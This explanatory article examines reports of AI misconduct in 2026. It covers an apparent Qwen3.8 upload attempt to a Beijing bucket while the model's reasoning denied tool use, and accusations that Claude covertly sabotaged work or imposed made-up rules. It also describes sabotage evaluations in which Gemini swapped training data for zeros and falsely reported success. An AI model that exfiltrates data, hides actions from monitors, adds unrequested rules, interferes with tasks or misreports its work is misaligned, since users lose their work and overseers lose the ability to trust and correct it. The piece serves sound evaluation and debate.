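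According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead took these steps:

1. It listed the files in the temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer programs the machine had.
3. It read the DNS settings, which control how a computer looks up internet addresses.
4. It ran a curl command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud "bucket", a named storage space, in Beijing.
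5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection. It would have revealed very little anyway, since the text was only PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command did not include the file list or the DNS settings.

Just before the attempted upload, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would call no tools, and referred to an earlier exchange of messages that never took place. Anyone monitoring the agent only by reading its reasoning would have missed the attempt, and Cohere warned that a "reasoning trace is not a security boundary".

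Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. It calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such calls. This assumes that customers' tasks resemble Cohere's tests. The rate is also uncertain. If it is based on a single event, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times as high.

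When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. The task therefore probably doesn't trigger an upload every time, but one re-run can't show much more. If the model tried an upload in half of its attempts, a single re-run would still miss it half the time.

### "Secretly tried"

The headline of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), which AsiaOne (2026) repeated, is much stronger than the story's text. The text adds that the behaviour was rare, that the sandbox blocked it, and that Cohere could not determine whether it was deliberate or left over from training.

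The word "secretly" depends on the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions, since the upload command was visible in Cohere's logs. The reasoning could have been a deliberate cover story, but the invented conversation suggests that it no longer reflected what was happening.

Franzen's headline used "phone home", which implies that somebody was waiting for the data. Franzen later sent a request to the same address, and Alibaba Cloud replied that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed during Cohere's test, so this doesn't settle the question. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) points out that somebody else could claim the unused name. If other copies of the model produced the same address, that person could receive their uploads without tampering with the model.

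Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". One version had done so in a published trace, but that is weak evidence for a claim about Qwen models in general.

The Reuters headline called Cohere a "rival". Cohere sells its own models to companies and governments, in competition with free Chinese models. It also plans to buy AISLE, the AI security company where Mada showed how cheaply someone can plant a backdoor. In its report, Cohere urged governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the US had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products a week earlier.

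These interests are a good reason to ask for the raw evidence. Developers did, and that evening Cohere published a record of the session and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

### Cohere's follow-up tests

To find out what had prompted the upload, Cohere gave the model part of its recorded session and the start of a network command, then had it complete the text hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model wrote the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although its sandbox contained none.

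Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common watchlist address was an Alibaba file proxy.

Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour it wanted to study. The jump from 4% to 92% supports this objection, because a command to save a download needs an address to download from, and a model trained on thousands of such commands will supply one. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without this steering. That is a fair answer, and it makes the original session much more important evidence than the percentages.

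*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists several other objections. Cohere published only one session, and the record stops before the result of the upload. The script only has the model continue text from just before the address, and doesn't run any commands. The addresses the model produced included Amazon and Microsoft servers as well as placeholders.

Cohere also published no comparable results for its own models or other companies' models. If an American model sent test strings to Amazon's cloud about as often, the Qwen result would be evidence of a common fault in AI agents rather than one specific to Alibaba.

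### Check Point's 64 replays

*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, published by the security company Check Point on 29 October 2026, describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point gave the model the recorded session up to the end of the test string, and the model had to fill in the destination.

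The 64 replays produced 52 different host names (the part of an address that identifies a server). Some looked like the names of machines on a local network, and others were invalid. Wes concludes that this weakens the theory that the model was targeting one fixed destination.

The replays can't show how often the model tries to upload something, because the upload command was already half-written when each one began. Let a be the probability that a fresh run of the task reaches an upload command, and b the probability that the model then picks a particular destination. The probability that a fresh run tries to upload to that destination is

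a × b

Check Point's replays help to estimate b, but they would look the same whatever the value of a. Suppose b is 10%. If a is one in 100,000, the model would try that destination once in a million runs. If a is one in ten, it would do so once in a hundred runs, which would be an emergency.

Check Point also started runs earlier in the session and found that swapping the order of "curl" and "wget" in the model's check for transfer programs changed how often the model then wrote a curl network command. But Check Point acknowledged that these runs also began after the model had started to use a tool.

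The 64 replays are still enough to test for a fixed destination. They produced 52 different names, so no single name can have appeared more than 13 times, or about 20% of the time. Allowing for chance, the true share of any one name in that context is very unlikely to be above a third. A backdoor that always sent data to the same server would have produced far fewer different names.

The 64 replays could have missed a rarer destination, since a name that never appears in them could still have a true share of up to about 5%. Different names can also lead to the same company, because each Alibaba Cloud bucket can have its own host name, so one can't tell from the figure of 52 how many of the destinations belonged to Alibaba. In Cohere's own tests, the model generated an Alibaba Cloud host more often than any other destination.

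### Backdoor, habit or confusion?

There are three main explanations for the upload attempt, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How the evidence compares |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Uploads recur when a trigger is present, go somewhere the attacker can read, and carry something valuable | The re-run was normal, the destinations varied, the bucket did not exist when Franzen checked, and the text was worthless |
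| Habit learned in training | Rare uploads of dummy text to addresses like those in the training exercises | This fits the test string, the rarity and the Alibaba addresses, but confirming it would take Alibaba's training records |
| Confusion about the task | Network commands that imitate the attack, mainly in tasks about such attacks | This fits the use of curl, but the rule was meant to detect a download and the model tried an upload |

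Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a simple backdoor, in which a Qwen model was trained to respond to the phrase "summarize today's meetings" by collecting passwords and sending them to a fixed address. Cohere found no such trigger or theft. The worthless test string is weaker evidence against a backdoor than it seems, because a careful attacker might test the connection before sending anything valuable. The sandbox blocked the test, so nobody knows what the model would have done after a successful upload.

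The second explanation is that the model learned the behaviour in training. As Сизов describes agent training, a model practises in thousands of simulated workplaces and receives a reward whenever it completes a task. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, another of Cohere's co-founders, said that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training, and that a model's intent was hard to determine.

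Another of Cohere's tests fits this explanation. The model tried to create a disk in the computer's memory without administrator rights. When the system refused, the model tried to get those rights within its own isolated environment using a Linux feature. This looks like the work of an agent that has learned to get past obstacles, and it has no obvious connection with China.

Some supporters of the third explanation write detection rules professionally. In posts that Franzen quotes, they say an analyst might run a harmless version of an attack to see what it leaves in the logs. That is a sensible way to test a rule, but the model uploaded a string, while a test of this attack would have downloaded and run a script. The model also said it would use no tools, which fits badly with a plan to run a test.

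The second and third explanations can both be right. The model may have started running network commands because it was confused about the task, and it may have used the Beijing address out of habit. Together, they explain most of the evidence without assuming that anyone planned the upload attempt. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) says that researchers whom TechCrunch interviewed or cited also considered a training quirk more likely than espionage. Сизов reports that one early sceptic examined the published session and found convincing evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

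On the four levels of evidence, the upload attempt counts as shown in a laboratory, by Cohere, and the claim of a backdoor counts as argued only. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen, but its silence is not evidence for either side.

### What users can decide now

Companies can limit what an agent does without knowing what caused the upload attempt. A model only produces text, so it can't upload anything unless other software runs its commands on a machine with a network connection. Someone who uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a chatbot with no tools is therefore not exposed to this problem. For agents, Cornelißen recommends allowing outgoing connections only to approved destinations, blocking the address that supplies cloud access keys, and recording all commands, including those that fail.

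Wes would also withhold broad independent authority from this model until someone investigates further. That is reasonable, since an agent that sends data somewhere nobody asked it to is unsafe even if it does so by accident. The cause matters much more to a government considering a ban, because a planted backdoor would be a reason to distrust everything else from the same developer, while a habit picked up in training might turn up in any country's models.

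### Tests that could separate the explanations

Anyone can test this further because the model's weights are public. The most useful experiment would run the whole task from the beginning, with no half-written commands, on a machine containing fake passwords and documents. The machine would be connected to a simulated internet that accepts uploads. If the model made a successful test upload and then sent the passwords, the case for a backdoor would be much stronger. If it uploaded only dummy text and then returned to the detection rule, habit or confusion would be more likely.

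Testers might need about 300,000 runs to see behaviour this rare even once. They could reduce this number by measuring the rate in stages. Suppose one fresh run in 100 explores the machine, one in 50 of those goes on to write a network command, and one in 20 of those commands is an upload. The overall rate is then one in 100,000 (100 × 50 × 20), but a few thousand runs would be enough to measure each stage. Testers would have to start the later stages from many different sessions, since the one Cohere recorded may be unusual.

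Testers could change the task to find out whether the upload attempt came from habit or confusion. If the model is confused about how to test its rule, uploads should become much rarer when the task has nothing to do with curl or network attacks. If it has a general habit of saving files to Alibaba's cloud, uploads should also appear in other work, such as organising documents. Running the same tasks on models from other companies would show whether they have similar habits but use different addresses.

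The model's written reasoning might also help identify a trigger. *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning* describes backdoored models that mentioned their trigger word and treated it as a request for a harmful answer. If Qwen's reasoning mentioned the same odd phrase before several uploads, testers could add that phrase to new tasks and see whether uploads became more common. Not finding such a phrase would be weaker evidence, because Qwen's reasoning was already wrong about what the model was going to do.

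Alibaba could probably answer more of this question than any outsider. Its cloud records may show whether the bucket ever existed and who owned it. It could also search its training data for PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123 and the Beijing address. Finding both in the same old training exercise would be strong evidence for a learned habit, especially if Alibaba let an independent reviewer see the original files.

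## Did Claude secretly sabotage its users' work?

Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Alibaba intended the Qwen upload attempt, but Anthropic admits that for about two days in June 2026 it deliberately limited some of Claude's answers on AI research without notifying the people who had asked. In November, developers made a much broader accusation, that Claude was covertly sabotaging work by deliberately making it worse and hiding this. They had evidence of disappointing results and, in one case, of changes a customer did not want, but nobody has shown that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage its users.

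### The hidden limits of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, plus extra safeguards. If a Fable user asked for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, the product openly passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Requests about building the most advanced language models got different treatment. The model would still answer them, but less effectively. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one paragraph of the 319-page card described these limits as "not visible to the user".

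*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes more of the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods. That is, Anthropic could change the instructions the model received, push its internal activity in a chosen direction, or attach a small set of separately trained weights.

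Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share could be much larger within those organisations. If they accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send much more traffic than average, so the real share was probably lower.

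Anthropic's reason was that Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop a competing model. A hidden limit is also harder to get around, since a user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it passes.

Critics mainly objected that an honest researcher could not notice a false alarm. A researcher who was refused could use another tool, but might spend weeks building on a weakened answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* said that a researcher would never know whether a given request had been affected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase its lead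 over everyone else.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. The company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, people using Anthropic's apps get a notice that another model has answered, and developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a stated reason.

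The June policy came close to covert sabotage, because Anthropic deliberately reduced the quality of some answers and hid this from the people who received them. The term needs qualifying for two reasons. Anthropic published the policy on the day of release, although few customers would have found it. The card also did not describe adding deliberate errors, which is different from giving a less capable answer.

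The evidence for June is Anthropic's admission. Reports from the time quote the policy, but none includes a weakened answer that a user caught, perhaps because such answers are so hard to recognise. The revised card says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user could easily have taken for ordinary mistakes.

### The disclosed limit in Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and said it had again held back some of the model's abilities, this time during training. Boero (2026) reported this the same day in *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic*, two weeks before the accusations began.

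According to the announcement, as summarised in *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In such work, Fable 5.2 is only about as good as another Claude model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic said the limit did not affect ordinary machine learning, coding by agents, or research into how models work internally. It also said that nothing altered these abilities while the model was running, whereas the June safeguard had done so.

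A customer could therefore find Fable 5.2 disappointing at designing a language model, and Anthropic would agree that it had caused this. But most of the November complaints were about other kinds of work.

### Schirano's posts

The dispute began on 24 November, when the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The post received nearly three million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had also built "DoNotSabotage", an add-on that redirects work from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon.

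Schirano's LinkedIn profile lists contract work for Anthropic, so the complaint came from someone who knew the products well. Schirano had evidently seen Claude do bad work on research tasks, but inferred that it did so on purpose. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that Schirano supported this inference partly by saying that Claude admitted "it was a mistake" when confronted.

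None of the reports of these posts includes a task that others could rerun. A useful comparison would give Claude and another model the same research task and starting files, several times each. DoNotSabotage makes this comparison harder because once all the work goes elsewhere, Schirano can no longer see when Claude would have done it well.

### Astropulse's image models

On 27 November a developer who posts as Astropulse offered a more concrete comparison, showing pictures from two image-generating models side by side. Astropulse had trained both on the developer's own work, one with Claude's help and the other with Gemini Neon's. The Claude project had run for 24,000 training steps and the Gemini one for only 4,000. According to Cornelißen, Astropulse had been sceptical of the sabotage claims before trying this.

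The pictures are evidence that one project went better than the other, but the step counts may exaggerate the contrast. In each step, a model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly, and batch sizes can differ. A run of 24,000 steps with eight images each would cover 192,000 images, while 4,000 steps with 64 images each would cover 256,000, so the run with fewer steps could have included more training.

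A fair comparison would use the same images, starting weights, batch size and computing budget for both assistants. It would also need repeated runs, because Astropulse compared only one project with one other, and a single poor choice early on, such as a bad learning rate, can spoil a whole run. The order of the attempts matters too, because someone who has watched one fail usually gives better instructions the second time.

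Astropulse then had Gemini Neon audit other projects that Claude had worked on. The developer wrote that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and that removing its changes made the finished models run 1.6 times faster. This is the easiest of Astropulse's claims to verify, because anyone with the code could check the speed. But a second programmer looking for ways to speed up a program often finds some, even when the first was honest. Astropulse could test this by giving the same code to a fresh session of Claude and asking for the same improvement. If Claude also made it 1.6 times faster, it would be much less plausible that Claude had slowed the code deliberately.

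Image generation is also outside the limit that Anthropic announced for Fable 5.2. If Claude really did worse there, either the limit applied more broadly than Anthropic said or something else was the cause.

### Keeper's logs

Jake Kozloski runs Keeper.AI, a matchmaking company. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, reports his complaint that Claude quietly added rules to the company's attraction model so that it ignored users' stated preferences about skin colour. He also accused Claude of deliberately breaking a model that estimated people's IQ.

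Keeper had better evidence than the other two because Kozloski published extracts from its Claude and Slack logs. In them, Claude appeared to obstruct an engineer who was trying to let users match by race and skin colour. Kozloski concluded that Claude had made up a moral rule and used its sub-agents, the helper agents it directs, to disguise where the rule came from.

If Claude changed the code against instructions and did not tell the engineer, it deliberately and secretly interfered with a customer's work. That would meet the definition of covert sabotage even if Anthropic had never wanted it. A commercial motive seems unlikely, since a matchmaking service doesn't compete with Anthropic. An ethical objection is a much more plausible motive, at least for skin colour.

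The complete session would show whether Claude mentioned the rule in a summary or code comment that the engineer missed. It would also show what Keeper had told Claude about discrimination, since an earlier instruction to treat users fairly might have led to the rule. A simple control would be to ask for the same feature with height instead of skin colour. If Claude built the height filter properly every time but kept disabling the skin colour filter, a coding error would be a poor explanation. The IQ model needs a different control, because it may be impossible to estimate IQ well from a dating profile.

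### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X on the night of 27–28 November that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that mistakes another agent could find were not sabotage. Arbus called the hidden limits of June a mistake and said that people were now circulating screenshots of the outdated system card. Arbus added that the limit in Fable 5.2 reduced what the model could do but did not secretly damage anyone's work.

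Arbus thought many of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude holds too firmly to rules it made for itself earlier in a long task. Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which did not have Fable 5.2's training changes. Arbus advised users to have Claude list the rules it had made and to delete any they did not want.

Arbus and Kozloski describe nearly the same behaviour for Keeper. Both say Claude made up a rule and stuck to it. They disagree about whether "overcaution" is an adequate name for this. That depends on whether Claude told the engineer, because an unwanted rule hidden inside the product can cause real harm, whatever the assistant's reasons, while one it announces is annoying.

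The explanation fits Astropulse's case less well. A self-made rule such as "never change the training settings without permission" could waste thousands of steps, but nobody has published such a rule from that project. Ordinary incompetence would explain the case just as well. Cornelißen notes that other developers found Claude and OpenAI's Codex equally clumsy on tasks that weren't well documented.

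Arbus asked affected users for their session IDs so that Anthropic could look up what happened. The offer is sensible, but it means the accused company would examine the evidence. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, wrote that Anthropic had already lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, and also pointed to the limit in Fable 5.2. Before June, a developer who got a bad result from Claude had little reason to suspect Anthropic. Afterwards, developers knew that it had once been willing to weaken answers in secret, and a denial couldn't rule out that it was doing so again.

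The June episode is a good reason to investigate, but it is not direct evidence about November. In June, Anthropic put a hidden policy in a public document and dropped it within two days of criticism. If the company were now running a secret programme across image models and dating services, it would be hiding far more than it hid in June and lying about it.

### Did Claude give up on 63% of research tests?

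In *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, Kowalski (2026) suggests another explanation, that the model sometimes stops early. Kowalski reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Fable users might see the same behavior, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model.

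The 63% figure is second-hand and hard to interpret on its own. If the model had instructions to run an experiment, failing to do so 63% of the time would be a serious fault. If it was free to decide whether an experiment was worthwhile, some of those results could be reasonable. Readers would also need the number of tests and the results for other models. The figure comes from tests of a particular kind, so it would be wrong to say that Claude abandons 63% of its users' research.

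Giving up is also different from sabotage, as long as the model reports it. The danger comes when a model claims to have done work it skipped. Anthropic's June system card describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, said it had tested some work end to end when it had not. In another case, the model tried to claim that a human had written its code to avoid a second review.

The second case is hard to dismiss as a mistake, since a false claim about who wrote the code served to get around a check. These examples weaken the defence that such behaviour is always accidental. They also weaken the theory that Anthropic directs it at competitors, because the company reported the examples as failures by its own model.

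### Why a confession proves little

Users often ask a model whether it gave a bad result on purpose. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, so after an hour of complaints it is likely to apologise. 凤凰网 reports Breunig's warning that models almost always apologise, even when they made a good choice.

What matters is how often an innocent model confesses. Suppose that one disappointing session in 100 involves real sabotage, that Claude admits it in 95% of those sessions, and that it also admits sabotage in 80% of the innocent ones. The probability of sabotage after a confession is then:

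(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 1.2%

The confession has barely changed the original 1%. These rates are invented, but a tester could measure how often Claude confesses in innocent sessions by accusing it of sabotaging code that people had already checked and found sound.

A confession is more credible when outside evidence supports it. In a staged test described below, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted that it had replaced a file with zeros and gave the file's location. The session record already contained the command that created the file. By contrast, an admission that "it was a mistake" doesn't admit intent and gives an investigator nothing to look for.

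### Why another model's audit proves little

An AI auditor can find real faults in code but is much worse at identifying motives, because a slow loop looks the same whether its author was careless, rushed or malicious. If the person requesting the audit mentions sabotage, the auditor may also describe ordinary faults as sabotage.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose Claude makes 400 separate coding decisions in a project, all of them honest, and an auditor mistakes 1% of honest decisions for sabotage. The auditor would report about four acts of sabotage on average, and would report at least one in about 98% of such projects (1 − 0.99^400).

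Professional testers have this problem too. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute used language models to look for sabotage in records of other models' work. The automated judges reported some cases, but staff read them and attributed all of them to the judges' errors.

Astropulse could have tested Gemini as an auditor by giving it a mixture of code from Claude, Gemini, GPT and human programmers, with the names removed. If Gemini found "active decisions" to slow down the human code about as often as in Claude's, the audit would be no evidence against Claude. Using a rival company's model as the only judge also creates avoidable doubt, even if Gemini has no bias against Claude.

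### What controlled tests have found

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers design the task and keep a complete record. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as research agents inside an AI company. The models carried out safety research without human help across 297 scenarios. In some, the research threatened the model's own continued operation. The institute found no case of a model starting to sabotage the work on its own.

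If each scenario counts as an independent try, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% for each model. This is reassuring, but the institute also found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

In a second test, the institute gave the models a half-finished task in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work as benign despite reasoning otherwise in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The result matters most when one agent takes over another's work on a shared project. It doesn't show how often Claude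 would begin sabotage by itself.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model started covert sabotage. The agent was working on a fictional project to remove a model's ability to examine its own internal states. It had already objected on ethical grounds, and the project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages.

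In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would only lead the team to restart it. It created a file of zeros that the training program would load in place of the real data. The training ran for three hours and changed almost nothing, and Gemini reported that it had completed successfully. It revealed the substitution only when the project leader asked detailed questions about which data the training had used.

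The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covertly made one unauthorised backup. The other ten models, including five Claude models, never acted covertly in a combined 200 runs.

The Claude models did, however, interfere openly in 39 of their 100 runs, where they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. The rate ranged from two runs in 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6. Keeper's complaint describes similar behaviour, except that Kozloski says Claude hid what it was doing.

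Anthropic employs some of the researchers, and the study makes a competitor's model look bad. The researchers published all 240 transcripts, so outsiders can check how they classified each run. They acknowledge that they developed the scenario mainly by trying variations on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another scenario might have provoked other models, so the results are not a ranking. Each model had only 20 runs, so a Claude model that never acted covertly in those runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time in this scenario.

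### From a staged scenario to ordinary use

A staged test can show that a model is capable of covert sabotage and that certain conditions lead to it. Gemini's agent had a moral objection, had been overruled by a final decision, and had a way to interfere without anyone noticing. These conditions are normally all absent when a developer asks for help with an image generator, so the result of 11 out of 20 is very little evidence of how often Gemini would sabotage that developer. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they warn that their rates are rough.

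Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion mattered. A model that suspects a test might behave better, which is the usual worry, or it might play along with a dramatic story.

The tests used Claude models older than Fable 5.2 and gave them tasks about AI safety, so they are weak evidence about Fable 5.2's work on a customer's product. They do make one of the November explanations more believable, since they show that Claude models often act on their own ethical judgement when a task gives them a reason to object. As of 28 November, Cornelißen knew of no independent, repeatable investigation of the accusations.

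### A test that could settle it

The test would need to separate several explanations that can all produce the same bad result.

| Explanation | What testers should see |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Similar mistakes in AI work and in equally difficult work on other subjects, and from other companies' models |
| Open refusal | A refusal or a notice that another model has answered |
| Self-made rule | Changes that follow a rule from earlier in the session, become more common in long tasks, and stop when the user deletes the rule |
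| Trained limit | Fable 5.2 does about as well as Opus 5.5 on language-model design however the request is worded, and better on other work |
| Hidden degradation | The same calculation comes out worse when the request mentions a rival AI, with no notice to the user |

Testers would begin with pairs of tasks that need the same skills. In one version, Claude speeds up a program that multiplies large tables of numbers for a new language model. In the other, the calculation is identical but the names in the code refer to a weather forecast. A general lack of skill should affect both versions. If Claude did well on the weather version and badly on the language-model version, the subject would be affecting its performance.

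Other pairs of tasks would cover the actual complaints, such as training an image model and training a similar model for medical scans, or filtering matches by skin colour and filtering them by height. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini Neon would each do every task in fresh sessions, with the same files, instructions and computing budget.

Some AI tasks may simply be harder than their partners, so testers should compare the drop in Claude's success rate with the drop in another model's:

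G = (Claude on AI tasks − Claude on matched tasks) − (other model on AI tasks − other model on matched tasks)

If Claude succeeds in 50% of AI tasks and 70% of matched tasks, and the other model succeeds in 65% and 72%, G is −13 percentage points (−20 + 7). Hidden degradation could cause that gap, but so could the limit that Anthropic disclosed. Comparing versions of the same task with different names would help to distinguish the two causes.

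One run of each version, as in Astropulse's comparison, would be far too few. Testers need about 385 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%, and about 95 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 40%. Measuring G to the same precision takes roughly twice as many runs per group, because it combines four success rates instead of two. Random everyday requests would be a poor test, because if a hidden limit affected 0.03% of traffic, as in June, 10,000 requests would include only about three affected ones.

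Graders should not know which model produced the work or which explanation the testers expect. Wherever possible, they should use fixed measurements, such as the program's speed or an image model's accuracy on pictures not used to train it. Intent is harder to judge. The testers could secretly include some code that a person sabotaged and some with honest mistakes, then measure how well the graders tell them apart. If the graders can't, their opinion of Claude's motives should not count as evidence.

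The most important record would be a comparison of the model's changes with what it told the user. If the model reports a harmful change, that change is an error or open interference. Leaving one out could still be an oversight, so testers would look for a pattern, such as a model that reports its other changes accurately but repeatedly omits the harmful ones. The model's written reasoning might help, but Cohere's Qwen test showed that a model's reasoning can badly mismatch its actions.

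An independent group should publish its predictions before starting. It should use ordinary paid accounts and not tell Anthropic which ones, so that critics couldn't say the company had treated the testers differently. If the same calculation still came out worse under an AI label, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a filter on Anthropic's servers or something the model had learned in training. Settling that would require Anthropic to let an auditor inspect the server records for those sessions.

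## What evidence of sabotage did US courts ask for in the Anthropic case?

In early 2026, months before developers accused Claude of sabotaging their projects, the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work, partly because it feared the company might sabotage its own models. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Neither court required proof that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. In California, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government had any concrete reason to suspect that it would do so, and found none. In Washington, two of three appeals judges upheld a separate designation under a different law.

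### The two exceptions

Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used special versions of Claude called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms banned using these versions for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

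In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal paperwork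 followed on 3 March.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's case concerned a 2010 law, now section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, and the Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

### What the 2010 law is for

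Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that a global technology industry gave enemies a way into military systems. A supplier might, for example, deliver counterfeit parts or malicious code. Under the law, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

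The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier without the usual hearing, but he must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief.

### The government's case

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. He argued that the Pentagon would then be relying on a black box that a hostile company controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

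The government's argument is more persuasive about versions that Anthropic has not yet delivered, because Anthropic trains each model and could build in unwanted behaviour before handing it over. In a later filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly change how a model behaves before delivery to suit the company's moral views. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that government lawyers called AI models too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware.

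Research on backdoors supports part of this argument. A saboteur can choose a trigger that ordinary tests never contain, and existing scans can't rule out a backdoor. Anthropic also weakened some Claude Fable 5 answers without notice in June 2026, though in a commercial product and after the designation. If a failure could kill soldiers, even a small chance of sabotage might justify changing suppliers.

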